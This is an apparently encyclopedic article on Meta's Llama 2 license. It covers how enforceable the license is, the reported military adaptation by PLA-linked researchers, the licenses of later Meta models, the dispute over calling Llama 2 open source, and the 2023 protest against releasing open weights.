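The license probably restrains the grid operator effectively, because a utility has lawyers, a reputation and assets that a court could reach. Llama 2 makes mistakes that could be dangerous in a control room. Large websites and cloud companies are in a similar position to the utility. If one of their customers breaks the policy, Meta can point to a specific term and doesn't have to prove a crime. Restraining such organizations is useful because even well-meaning ones can cause accidents.

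The license does much less about deliberate misuse. Meta can't see what people do with Llama 2 on their own computers, so it depends on others to report violations to an email address it set up. Even then, someone has to find out who is responsible and show that Llama 2 wrote the text, rather than one of many similar models. If Meta ends a license, it can't check whether the person has deleted the weights. Having to give contact details before downloading might deter a few people, but the license lets anyone pass on copies, and people who get one that way may never deal with Meta.

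The license permits the retraining that critics worried about, because it does not forbid people to remove the chat model's refusals. Clause 1 allows modifications of any kind, and the acceptable use policy forbids harmful uses of the model but does not forbid making harmful versions of it. Someone who publishes a copy that answers everything could say that they have only exercised their right to modify and distribute the model. Meta could reply that the publisher has allowed others to misuse it, but Meta's case would be stronger if it knew of an actual misuse.

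Copyright could give Meta a stronger position because it binds people who never agreed to the license, but it is doubtful whether copyright protects weights. US law protects only works with a human author, and a training program set the billions of numbers in Llama 2 automatically. Meta could argue that its employees' choices of data and design make the weights their work, though no employee chose any particular number. The code and documentation are much easier to protect. The license grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights" without specifying what rights Meta has in the weights.

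If copyright doesn't protect the model, Meta would have to rely mainly on the license as a contract. Clicking "I Accept" clearly forms a contract, but copying the files from a friend may not. Although Meta treats any use as acceptance, courts can be reluctant to enforce terms that someone never saw.

Meta tried to enforce its terms on the first LLaMA by sending takedown requests after the leak. A website that receives such a request has little reason to argue about who owns the weights, so Meta may get them removed without a court deciding the question. This would be harder with Llama 2 because its license lets anyone who follows it post the model publicly, which the first LLaMA's terms did not. Meta would first have to show that whoever posted it had broken a term.

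### The Chinese military model and the American exception

A well-known case of apparent forbidden use came to light in November 2024. According to Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used Llama to build a tool with potential military uses. A longer version of the story in The Japan Times (2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which are under the army's Academy of Military Science. Their tool, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and provide reliable information for operational decisions.

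Accounts differ on which model the researchers used. The Japan Times version names the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* name "Llama 13B" and "Llama-13B", which normally means the first LLaMA. Both generations came in that size, so the number doesn't show which one they used. If it was Llama 2, the Acceptable Use Policy's ban on military use applied. If it was the first LLaMA, the earlier research-only license applied, and the researchers may have used a leaked copy.

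The Decoder reports that the team fine-tuned the model on 100,000 sets of military conversation data, and that their paper doesn't specify how the military would use the chatbot. It was a research project, and the paper is not evidence that Chinese forces relied on it. The researchers published under their own names and institutions, so this was about the easiest kind of violation to discover. Meta responded that military use of its models violates its terms. It had few other options, because it could hardly make a foreign army's institutes delete their copies, and a California court's judgment would have little effect on them.

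RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, drew the same lesson about the later Llama 3. Meta's policy for Llama 3 also bans military applications, but people can adapt the model for military purposes once it is released.

Within days of the Reuters story, Meta relaxed the ban for the United States. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced that Meta was making Llama available to government agencies and contractors working on national security. Gizmodo saw this as a shift away from Meta's use policy. Fortune (2024) quoted the announcement's example of Scale AI, a defense contractor in which Meta had invested, fine-tuning Llama for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

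Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* notes that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand got similar access. The following year, Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) argued that wide adoption of models like Llama would be essential to keeping America and its allies ahead in AI.

Meta was entitled to make this exception, because the owner of a license can always give someone extra permission. But its policy had listed military use among activities that risk death or injury, and planning an army's operations surely belongs in that category. After November 2024, the ban meant only that armies needed Meta's approval, and no longer that Meta considered Llama unsuitable for war.

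Until Meta made its exception, the ban on military use hindered the armed forces Meta wanted to help more than the ones it didn't. American contractors had good reason to obey, since they depend on government business and Meta could easily sue them, while the Chinese researchers had no such reason and ignored the ban. Any ban on use has this weakness if its author can't enforce it, including the bans on fraud and malware.

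### The terms of Meta's later models

Meta eased the training ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Developers could now use its output to train other models, provided that they put "Llama" at the start of the name of any such model they distributed. In the Llama 2 license, the ban came directly after the duty to obey the law and the Acceptable Use Policy. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* ends its conditions on use with that duty and omits the ban.

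The Llama 3.2 license kept the threshold of 700 million users but counted them as of Llama 3.2's release. Because Meta reset the date with each new license, a startup that outgrows the limit can use Llama 2 forever but needs permission for any later Llama released after it passes 700 million users.

Starting with Llama 3.2 in September 2024, Meta also did not license people living in the European Union, or companies based there, to use its multimodal models, which can handle images as well as text. It kept this restriction for Llama 4 in 2025. People in the EU could still use finished products that contained the models.

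Meta took the opposite approach with Muse Glimmer, the small model it released in August 2026. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Meta published the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that many other companies use. Apache 2.0 has no user threshold, no ban on training other models and no list of forbidden uses. People who distribute the model must still pass on the license and keep its notices, and anyone who sues over patents in the model loses the patent rights the license grants. The license would allow all five of the users above to do what they wanted with Muse Glimmer.

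Two months later, Meta returned to its own license terms for the much larger Muse Spark Open. Meta says the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, but its announcement gives no figures. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service, which customers use over the internet, and its gross revenue has exceeded $20 million over a 12-month period. Developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software pay nothing. Products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open".

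Under these reported terms, the commercial restriction affects different companies than Llama 2's did. A social network with 800 million users could build the model into its app without asking, as long as it didn't sell access to the model. A cloud company with $25 million in revenue would need an agreement to rent the model out, although it would have been far too small to reach the Llama 2 threshold. The revenue test also doesn't appear to depend on the release date, so a small hosting company could reach the limit as it grows.

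Riley reports that Meta again banned military and critical infrastructure uses. The power company can therefore run its grid with Muse Glimmer but not with Muse Spark Open, the more capable of the two.

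## The dispute over calling Llama 2 open source

Meta called Llama 2 open source, although its license excluded some very large companies and banned many uses. Many programmers considered the label false because the license didn't meet the written definition of "open source", which had existed for decades. Others objected less to the license than to Meta withholding data and code, or to the credit it received for openness. Critics often raised these complaints together, but resolving one might not resolve the others.

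### Where Meta used the term

In its announcement of 18 July 2023, Meta called Llama 2 "the next generation of our open source large language model". It also wrote that it was ready to "open source" the model and that its "open source approach" promoted transparency. Vaughan-Nichols (2023) reported in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes* that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told BBC radio that open source would make Llama 2 "safer and better".

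Elsewhere in the same announcement, Meta described an "open approach" and supporters who believed in "open innovation". The technical report refers to an "open release strategy". Unlike "open source", these phrases have no agreed definition, so nobody could show that Meta had misused them.

### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria that a software license must meet. The definition grew out of guidelines from Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system. Two of the criteria matter most for Llama 2:

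- **Point 5:** the license must not discriminate against any person or group.
- **Point 6:** the license must not restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that point 5 exists because a project benefits when the widest range of people can contribute, and that point 6 is mainly there to stop licenses from excluding commercial users. Neither explanation deals with dangerous uses, although the wording of point 6 covers them.

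The definition allows some conditions. A license may, for example, require a modified program to have a different name. It may also remind users that they must obey export laws, but it may not make those laws terms of the license.

### The objection to the license

Within days of the release, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* applied these criteria to Llama 2. Companies with more than 700 million users must ask Meta's permission, which breaches point 5 by treating some users differently from others. The Acceptable Use Policy prohibits certain purposes, which breaches point 6. The Initiative accepted that Meta might want to limit use by its competitors, but said that doing so meant the license was not open source.

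Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director, told Vaughan-Nichols that Meta's terms allowed only "some" commercial use. He read the threshold as a warning to any startup that might grow as big as Amazon, although later growth doesn't count. The license breaches point 5 whether or not that reading is correct. Stephen O'Grady, an analyst of open-source licensing, said, "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook."

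The Initiative's objection to the Acceptable Use Policy is harder for an outsider to accept, since most of the policy forbids things like fraud and terrorism. The first of the Initiative's two reasons is that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out to be valuable. Linux ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because its license allowed those uses. Meta's policy ruled out use in critical infrastructure and work with controlled substances, both of which could benefit society.

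The second reason concerns rules that only require users to obey the law. Laws differ between countries, and some are unjust. A journalist who used Llama 2 to edit an article that is illegal to publish in her country would already risk prosecution. If the license required her to follow the law, she would also breach a contract with Meta.

The executive director of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, told Vaughan-Nichols that the policy's prohibitions were so broad that Meta could apply them subjectively. She asked whether a mass email might count as spam, or a critical article as defamation. She also said that Meta had apparently held no public consultation on the license, though she would expect one in any serious attempt to introduce a new license.

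On 21 July, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes its own language models, praised Llama 2's license as Meta's most permissive yet but accused the company of continuing to "spread misinformation" by calling the model open source. The statement appears in The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* (2023).

The critics were right that Llama 2's license does not meet the Open Source Definition, because it fails points 5 and 6. The Initiative asked Meta to stop describing the model as open source, but Meta continued. The Initiative could not force a correction because it holds no trademark on "open source".

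### The objection to missing data and code

A license determines what people may do with the material they receive, but it doesn't guarantee that they receive everything they need to study or rebuild the model. This problem hardly arises with ordinary software, because the Open Source Definition also requires the source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. It is unclear what that form is for a language model. Fine-tuning Llama 2 requires the weights, while finding out why it generates a false statement, or retraining it without a certain website, requires the training data.

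Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands built a grading system around this problem. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, graded chat models on 13 features, from training data to scientific papers, and marked each as open, partly open or closed. Their first survey appeared just as Meta released Llama 2 and didn't include it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, extended the list to 14 features and compared Llama 2 in detail with BloomZ, a chat model from an international research collaboration called BigScience. Their main findings were:

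| Feature | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | Code for training, fine-tuning and running the model | Scripts for running the model only |
| Initial training data | Documented in detail | A vague general description |
| Weights | Freely available | Available after a request for access |
| Fine-tuning data | Described and documented | Mostly undisclosed |
| Peer-reviewed papers | Several | None known |
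| Data sheet (a standard description of the training data) | Yes | No |
| License | Apache 2.0 for the code, a Responsible AI License for the weights | Meta's own license |

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that Llama 2 was "at best open weights" and closed in almost every other respect. In a webinar for the Open Source Initiative, summarized in its *Opening up ChatGPT*, they called Llama 2 the least open of all the models that claimed to be open. The later Llama 3 did no better. A table in Nature's *Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open* (2024) shows five of Llama 3's grades: closed for code, training data and scientific preprint, and partly open for weights and for access through an online service. BloomZ was open on all five.

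The last row of the comparison shows that the two complaints are distinct. BloomZ's Responsible AI License also forbids harmful uses, so it breaches point 6 just as Meta's policy does, and neither set of weights qualifies as open source by the Initiative's test. Yet Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wrote that of the two models, only BloomZ could substantially claim to be open source. Conversely, if Meta had released Llama 2 under a standard open-source license, the Initiative's complaint about its terms would have disappeared, but only one of the 14 Radboud features would have changed.

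The European think tank Open Future pointed out in *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023) that the paper on the first LLaMA had listed the sources of its training data. The Llama 2 report described them only as publicly available. Open Future suspected that Meta had come to see its training data as a liability. The fine-tuning data was also worth protecting. Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons of answers, and Nathan Lambert estimated in *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM* (2023) that they cost at least $8 million. Meta released neither that data nor the reward models it had trained on it.

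*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a second grading exercise, published by Stanford University that October, scored ten major developers on how much they disclosed about their best-known models. Llama 2 came first with 54 points out of 100, against an average of 37, which seems at first to contradict the Radboud result. The table shows its scores in some of the categories where it did well or badly, as percentages of the available points.

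| Category | Llama 2 | BloomZ | Average of ten developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Labor (the people who produced or labeled data) | 29 | 86 | 17 |
| Computing used | 57 | 14 | 17 |
| Training methods | 75 | 100 | 48 |
| Access to the model | 100 | 100 | 57 |
| Risks | 57 | 0 | 24 |
| Measures against risks | 60 | 0 | 26 |

The Stanford researchers mostly compared Llama 2 with closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the Radboud researchers compared it with other models whose developers called them open. The Stanford index also gives developers points for describing risks and how they addressed them. Meta therefore earned points for its long account of safety testing, while BloomZ received none of those points, even though its developers disclosed more about its data and labor. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse objected that the Stanford index, unlike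 their own, did not let outsiders examine and contest individual scores.

Meta told the public more than its main competitors did but still left out much of what another laboratory would need to reproduce its work. Some of the industry's secrecy was a choice. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies prepared standardized reports and disclosed new information for the index's second edition, seven months after the first, and the average score rose to 58 and the highest to 85.

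### The objection to unearned credit

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accuse Meta and other companies of "open-washing", by which they mean gaining goodwill for openness while withholding the information needed for real scrutiny of a model. They compare it to fair-trade coffee, which began as a way to give farmers better terms. In their account, Starbucks and Nestlé then turned fair trade into a marketing tool by weakening the standards.

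They say that mainstream outlets repeated Meta's claim almost without exception, which is too strong for Llama 2. Some coverage does support them, including Confino's article in Fortune, whose headline stated that Zuckerberg had made Meta's models open source. But the press coverage that the Initiative collected on 20 July, under the headline *Meta's new 'open source' AI isn't so open after all* (2023), includes one article that called the model "open-source" and another that called it "source-available", a common term for software that people can inspect but not use freely.

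The researchers also argue that open-washing harms smaller projects, because a large company that gets credit for openness without doing the work draws funding and attention away from groups that publish everything. This is plausible, but they give no funding figures. Ali Farhadi runs the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that discloses far more about its OLMo model than Meta does about Llama. He told The Economist in 2024 that his institute loved and celebrated the Llama models, "but they are just not open source" (*Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community*).

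The label can also matter legally, for example under the EU AI Act, which has an exemption for open-source models. Maffulli alleged in The Economist that Meta might be "abusing" the term to get such lighter regulation. That would be hard to prove for Llama 2, which Meta released a year before the Act became law. However, Meta was already using the label while legislators were negotiating the exemption.

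### How Meta and others answered

Meta's main defense was that openness comes in degrees. The Economist reported that the company objected to the Initiative's binary approach and thought a spectrum better suited the cost and complexity of large models. According to the same report, Meta also argued that only a few models met the Initiative's draft criteria for AI, and that none of those were among the most advanced.

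This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about data and code. Publishing trillions of words of training text may infringe copyright or expose personal information, and a company that spent millions on human judgments has an obvious reason not to give them to competitors. The Radboud researchers agree that openness is a matter of degree and based their method on that idea, but they found that Llama 2 was near the closed end.

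The reply doesn't address the complaint about the license. Meta could have removed the threshold of 700 million users without publishing any of its training data, and a model's size doesn't affect whether Snap may use it. Calling openness a spectrum is also a poor defense of a yes-or-no label like "open source". If openness has degrees, a company can state which degree it has reached, as Meta did when it wrote of an "open release".

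Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, gave a somewhat different defense in The Verge's *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023). She said that existing licenses were not designed for software that takes in vast amounts of outside data. Users might face copyright claims over the model's output, and ordinary licenses offer them little protection. She also described Meta's limited openness as a balance between the benefits of sharing and the possible costs to its business.

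Maffulli partly agreed with Pineau and told The Verge that "we definitely have to rethink licenses" for AI. But the problem she described would justify new terms about liability, while the disputed terms concern who may use the model and for what. Her remark about business costs explains the user threshold much better. Other developers were also managing with the old licenses. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that classic open-source licenses like Apache 2.0 were the most common among the text generators they surveyed.

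Meta could have defended the label by pointing to ordinary usage instead, since a term's meaning changes if enough people use it loosely. Interconnects' *If it's not fully closed ML, it's open*, a second essay by Lambert, quotes a writer on MongoDB, a database whose makers changed its license to stop Amazon from reselling it as a service. The Initiative doesn't recognize the new license, but according to this writer most developers still call MongoDB open source. Lambert disagreed that the distinction had stopped mattering. The defense would also rely on a change in usage that Meta, with its reach, was helping to cause.

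Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, a British organization for open technology, was less critical. She acknowledged that the Initiative had not approved the license, but called Llama 2 "a significant release of Open Technology" that would help move AI "from the hands of the few to the many". Her praise partly answers the complaint about unearned credit, because she gave it knowing what the license was.

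Lambert distinguished an open release from open source. The day after Llama 2 came out, he corrected the title of his first post and added that the model was "only an open release". In his second essay, he named two license clauses that kept the model from being open source, the user threshold and the ban on training other language models. He considered the missing information about data a bigger problem, because without it the public could not reproduce the model.

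Lambert accepted the first two complaints but still called the release the biggest moment of the year in open-source AI. He also admitted that people at companies committed to open source, including his own employer, Hugging Face, had used the term loosely to help their side against closed laboratories, so Meta was not solely responsible for the confusion. A supporter of the release gives up very little by accepting his distinction, since every benefit that Meta claimed for publishing the weights remains if one calls them an open release.

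### Open-source advocates and safety critics wanted opposite changes

People worried about misuse also criticized Meta's license and its use of the word "open", and protesters at its San Francisco office in September repeated the complaint about the label. But a license that met the Open Source Definition would have been worse from their point of view, because Meta could not have prohibited the use of Llama 2 for fraud, malware or weapons. Criminal law would still have applied, but Meta would have lost the right to terminate the license of anyone who used the model for those purposes.

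Removing the license's use restrictions would have sacrificed little protection against deliberate crime, which the license could hardly prevent. It would have made more difference for organizations that pay attention to their contracts, such as power companies. The Open Source Initiative would let a power company and its regulators decide whether Llama 2 was fit to help run a grid, as it does with Linux.

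In July 2023, the Open Source Initiative asked Meta to correct its description of Llama 2 as open source. This request did not conflict with safety, because Meta could have dropped the term and kept every restriction in place. A conflict arises only if Meta keeps the term and changes the license to fit it.

Open Future sought a middle position between the two groups. It thought an updated open-source standard could include restrictions on harmful use, because they might reconcile open research with ethics. It did not support the user threshold or the ban on training other models, which protected Meta from competitors and would hinder research. This distinction makes sense, and it shows that someone can oppose Meta's license without wanting all its restrictions removed. But if an open-source standard allowed bans on harmful use, someone would have to decide which uses are harmful, and the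 Initiative wrote point 6 so that licensors would not make such decisions.

The two groups had more in common on training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that systems whose developers disclose their data are safer because outsiders can audit them. Safety researchers would also like to know how much text about pathogens or hacking was in Llama 2's training data. They might object to publishing the dangerous text itself, but Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that experts should examine some data in private. Lambert thought people should discuss what counts as open source separately from AI risk, for fear that hostility in one debate would spread to the other.

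### The definition of 2024 and Meta's later labels

The Initiative had admitted in July 2023 that it wasn't certain the term "open source" could apply to a language model, and began work on a definition for AI. It published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires developers to release the weights and the code for training and running the system, on terms that let people use it for any purpose. Developers must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they don't have to publish the data.

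The new definition combines the complaint about licenses with a moderate version of the complaint about data, and Llama models failed on both counts. Some open-source advocates criticized the definition, and a few of them linked its supposed faults to Meta's use of the label. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* replied that Meta's open-washing was older than the definition, and that nobody needed the new definition to judge Llama 3, because its license still breached points 5 and 6 of the old definition. The Initiative also agreed with the Free Software Foundation that the license denied users the most basic freedom, to run the model for any purpose.

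The Initiative also complained that newer licenses excluded everyone in the European Union. This was an overstatement, because the exclusion covered only the models that handle images, but excluding people because of where they live clearly breaches point 5. In 2023 the Initiative had asked Meta to correct a word, but now it told its supporters to call on Zuckerberg and LeCun to change the license. Safety critics had no reason to object to the correction, but the license change would have required Meta to drop its bans on harmful use.

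The Radboud grading also continued with Llama 3.1. Dingemanse (2024) repeated the comparison with BloomZ in a guide for what is now the European Open Source AI Index, and again found that the two models differed greatly in openness, although their makers described both as open source.

Meta's first two open releases of 2026 fared differently under these criteria. Meta released Muse Glimmer, its small August model, under the Apache 2.0 license, which the Initiative has approved, so the complaint made about every Llama license did not apply. But an approved license doesn't oblige Meta to publish any training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had warned in 2024 that a company could put such a license on a model's weights, the hardest part to understand, and claim the benefits of open source without disclosing how it made them.

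For the much larger Muse Spark Open, Meta went back to a restrictive license but called the model "open-weight" instead of open source. The Radboud researchers had recommended that term for such releases, and the press largely followed. Kitson described it as a model with open weights, and Chen (2026) mentioned the restrictions in the headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. The model still has "Open" in its name, and its limits on hosting companies and on military use would fail points 5 and 6, as Llama 2's terms did, but Meta did not claim to meet them. In its announcement, Meta applied "open-source" only to Ice Cubes, another developer's social media app that it used to test the model.

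## The protest at Meta's San Francisco office

On Friday 29 September 2023, ten weeks after the release of Llama 2, a small group protested outside Meta's office at 250 Howard Street in San Francisco to demand that the company stop publishing model weights. They wanted Meta to change its policy before it had a model that could do serious damage. Some people who shared that worry thought the protesters were making the wrong accusations.

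### Who called the protest and what they demanded

Holly Elmore, the organizer, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had worked at a think tank. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, she said she began working on AI in April 2023, when polls showed strong public support for regulating it. Her larger goal was an indefinite worldwide pause on training AI more advanced than what already existed, but the Meta protest, the first she had organized, had a narrower demand.

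She announced it on 19 September on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Elmore (2023), in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, called Meta's most advanced models "fundamentally unsafe" because anyone could remove their safety measures. People could sign up through Facebook, an irony she noted in a footnote. The announcement listed three demands:

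- "Stop irreversible proliferation of model weights."
- "Take AI risks seriously."
- "Take responsibility for harms caused by your AIs."

The original version had a fourth, which told Meta to stop "free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community" and cited the Open Source Initiative's complaint about the label. Elmore deleted it two days before the protest, after other forum users criticized it.

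The demand about responsibility conflicted directly with the Llama 2 license, which requires developers to cover claims that others bring against Meta over the developers' use of the model. Elmore didn't say whether she wanted Meta to pay damages, accept legal liability or simply admit fault.

The organizers made a fuller case in their press release, which appears in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). They pointed out that Meta had also released the base model, which had no safety training, and warned that developers were increasingly turning language models into agents that act without a person supervising each step. Peter Park, an MIT researcher who also directed the advocacy group StakeOut.AI, said in the release that people were already using openly released models to make non-consensual pornography. He expected Llama 2 and its successors to make fraud and propaganda much easier.

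### What "irreversible proliferation" means

"Proliferation" usually refers to the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Elmore applied the word to weights because each download creates another copy outside Meta's control, and called the spread irreversible because Meta can't recall the copies, even if it later learns the model is dangerous. Weights spread far more easily than bombs, since anyone can copy a file but a country has to build each bomb. However, most people who downloaded Llama 2 wanted a chatbot or something to experiment on.

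The case for stopping early is that Meta can't take a release back. Suppose Meta publishes a more capable model every year, and one of them gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. Meta can withhold the next model, but the harmful one is already on thousands of computers. Nobody can say beforehand which release that will be, so Meta has to stop releasing models while they are still fairly harmless. Elmore made a similar argument about AI development in general, telling The Inside View that people who want to pause at the perfect moment are planning to brake just before a cliff without knowing where it is.

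This reasoning doesn't establish how early is early enough. Applied strictly, it would rule out publishing even very weak models, along with the research and products that depend on them. Elmore's answer was to regulate AI like medicines or airplanes, requiring developers to show that a system was safe before releasing it.

Someone who only wanted better tests could have been satisfied if Meta had retrained Llama 2 as an attacker might and published the results, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. The protesters' first demand has no exception for a model that passes such a test. Their comparison with medicines is milder, because regulators approve drugs that do well in trials. In their press release they also called for "responsible release", which could allow some releases. But regulators can withdraw a drug if the trials missed a side effect, or ground an airplane after a crash, while published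 weights cannot be recalled. A test for publishing them therefore has to be right the first time and anticipate training methods that nobody has invented yet. People who doubt that any test can do this have a reason to oppose open weights altogether.

Elmore also objected to the attitude of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. According to her, he had said he wasn't worried about bad actors getting powerful AI, even if it was superhuman. The press release described Meta as trusting that "good guy AIs" would defeat the bad ones, which Elmore called a Wild West. Zuckerberg defended a version of this idea in his August 2026 essay.

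### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

The most popular criticism of Elmore's announcement came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. His comment of 20 September received 125 points, more than the announcement's 114. Ngo argued that protests easily cause a backlash, so organizers have to be especially careful about what they say. He wanted two changes.

The first concerned the word "unsafe". Ngo said current models were far less dangerous than the systems most people in AI safety worried about. He argued that skeptics often dismissed AI safety because AI wasn't dangerous yet, and that a protest that seemed to be about chatbots saying bad things would encourage them. He suggested that Elmore protest against the policy of releasing weights, because of what future models could do, and not against the earlier releases.

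Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that future releases would be more unsafe because of what the models themselves could do. Ngo thought using one word for both claims was misleading, because a speaker can attract attention with the alarming meaning and retreat to the modest one when challenged. He expected the Llama models released so far to do considerably more good than harm. He wrote that if safety advocates kept warning of dangers that did not appear, they would carry "5 or 10 years worth of baggage" into the debates that mattered.

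Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, doubted the wording made much difference. He thought most of the public would take either version to mean Meta's AI work was bad, which was enough to put pressure on a company. He thought precision mattered later, when advocates negotiated with companies or helped draft laws. In his experience, protests with vague messages had won specific policies. He also thought that leaving out present dangers could backfire, since the press might then accuse the protesters of using distant risks as a distraction.

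A user called orthonormal answered that, with the vague approach, protesters who campaigned on moderate harms from today's models might get laws that addressed those harms but not the threat to human survival. Johnston replied that the same rules could address both, and that people with different worries could together support requiring the most advanced models to meet a long list of safety criteria, as nuclear power plants do.

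Others compared the protesters with climate activists. Greg Colbourn wrote that, as far as he knew, climate protests had not made climate scientists look like alarmists. simeon_c guessed that exaggeration had helped the climate movement and asked whether anyone knew of research on this. Neither cited evidence, and Ngo's fear of lost credibility was a prediction.

Elmore could have used Ngo's wording with little loss, since her argument for stopping early doesn't depend on Llama 2 being dangerous. She seems to have moved partway toward it. The press release's headline describes "sharing model weights", not the models, as fundamentally unsafe. But the announcement's opening sentence stayed the same.

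Ngo also objected to the demand about open source. He called it a "grab-bag accusation" that contradicted the other demands, because in it the protesters seemed to fault Meta for not being open enough, while in the others they faulted it for being too open. Johnston, who had defended Elmore against Ngo's first objection, agreed with this one.

Elmore said that people approve of open source because of its history in software, but that model weights are different. She added that Meta's terms were arguably anti-competitive, which weakened its claim that it only wanted to share tools. Ngo answered that Elmore's preferred policy was even further from open source than Meta's, and that Meta could reasonably claim some of the benefits of openness if it was partly open.

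Ben West defended Elmore by arguing that if Meta falsely claimed its models were curing cancer, people could fairly object to the claim even if they favored a policy that was less likely to cure it. Steven Byrnes replied that if Meta responded by promising to start curing cancer, onlookers would consider the complaint settled and be baffled when the protesters returned to say that this had made things worse. West and Elmore both found this persuasive. Elmore wrote on 27 September that the point was "maybe too subtle for a protest" and added, "I am learning!" The next day she reported that it had been difficult to make and "we ended up removing it where we could".

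West's logic was valid, since a person can want Meta to drop a false label without wanting it to become more open. But Byrnes was right about how the message would sound, and passersby would have had only a few seconds to read a sign.

Some readers questioned the choice of Meta. A user named Prometheus argued that three other large AI companies were racing toward superhuman AI while talking about safety, whereas Meta dismissed the dangers but lagged behind. This is a serious objection if the main worry is who builds such a system first. It matters less if the worry is the release of model weights, because a company that lags behind can still publish them.

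The protest also drew people who didn't support Elmore's larger goal. Matthew Barnett planned to attend, although at the time he was "vaguely against" trying to stop AI development and did not consider the Llama models dangerous. He wanted to challenge the idea that a company makes a model safe by making the original weights safe, and he thought a single bioterrorist attack would probably cancel all the benefits of Meta's releases. Another user, Linch, also planned to go, though he was unsure whether the protest would do more good than harm. One of his reasons was to counteract any bias from his funding, some of which probably came indirectly from Meta.

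### The afternoon of 29 September

Elmore scheduled the protest for four o'clock so that protesters could talk to employees on their way home, and described it beforehand as "peaceful and conversational". One forum user suggested rehearsing answers to employees' questions and trying to get at least one employee to come along for drinks afterward. Byrnes warned that when protesters once stood outside a firm where he worked, management emailed staff to suggest using a side door, and he used it.

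Estimates of the turnout differ. Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Elmore for The Inside View, asked whether it had been ten people handing out flyers. She said 25, and he said he hadn't counted. Her figure is the better of the two, though organizers have a reason to overestimate turnout. The news site DailyAI mentioned only "a group of protestors" and did not report any counter-protesters or a response from Meta.

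DailyAI reported that one banner read "Don't open source doomsday". Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, carried a sign that said "Careful Now". In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, published by jacobjacob, he explained that he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign. He said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy when he saw at least a 20 percent chance that it would make things worse.

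### How the press covered it

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported on the protest the following week. The opening of its article, reprinted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, contrasts the protesters' claim with the view that only an open approach can ensure trust in AI. According to Sumability's short summary, *Protesters Oppose Meta's Release of Open-Source AI Over Misuse Fears*, supporters of open source also argued in the article that openness enables research and that people can misuse secret models too. The point about misuse does not answer the complaint about irreversibility, because although closed models can cause harm, their makers can withdraw them.

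IEEE Spectrum also wrote that Meta had released the Llama 2 weights "without any restrictions", but the license does contain restrictions. The demand Elmore had deleted was about this mismatch between Meta's label and its actual terms. Deleting it made her message clearer but left this kind of mistake unchallenged.

DailyAI compared Meta's releases to a live grenade thrown into public, but ended by doubting that leaving AI to a select few would be any better. It quoted Elmore but no named opponent. It also repeated the sentence Ngo had wanted her to change, along with her newer statement that "releasing weights is a dangerous policy" and would become more so as models improved. Neither outlet mocked the protesters or twisted their words in these passages, which fits Johnston's expectation better than Ngo's. But Ngo worried more about credibility years later, which can't be judged from articles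 published in the first few days.

Some people evidently thought the protesters opposed open source in general. A user of X proposed a correction, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), saying that they objected to Meta's decision about its AI models, not to open source itself. At least one other participant rated the correction unhelpful.

### Later protests and what Elmore learned

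The next protest was on 21 October 2023. In *TOMORROW*, Elmore (2023) advertised it as the largest AI safety protest so far, with events in seven places across six countries. The organizers wanted the British government's upcoming AI safety summit to focus on safety rather than on promoting the industry.

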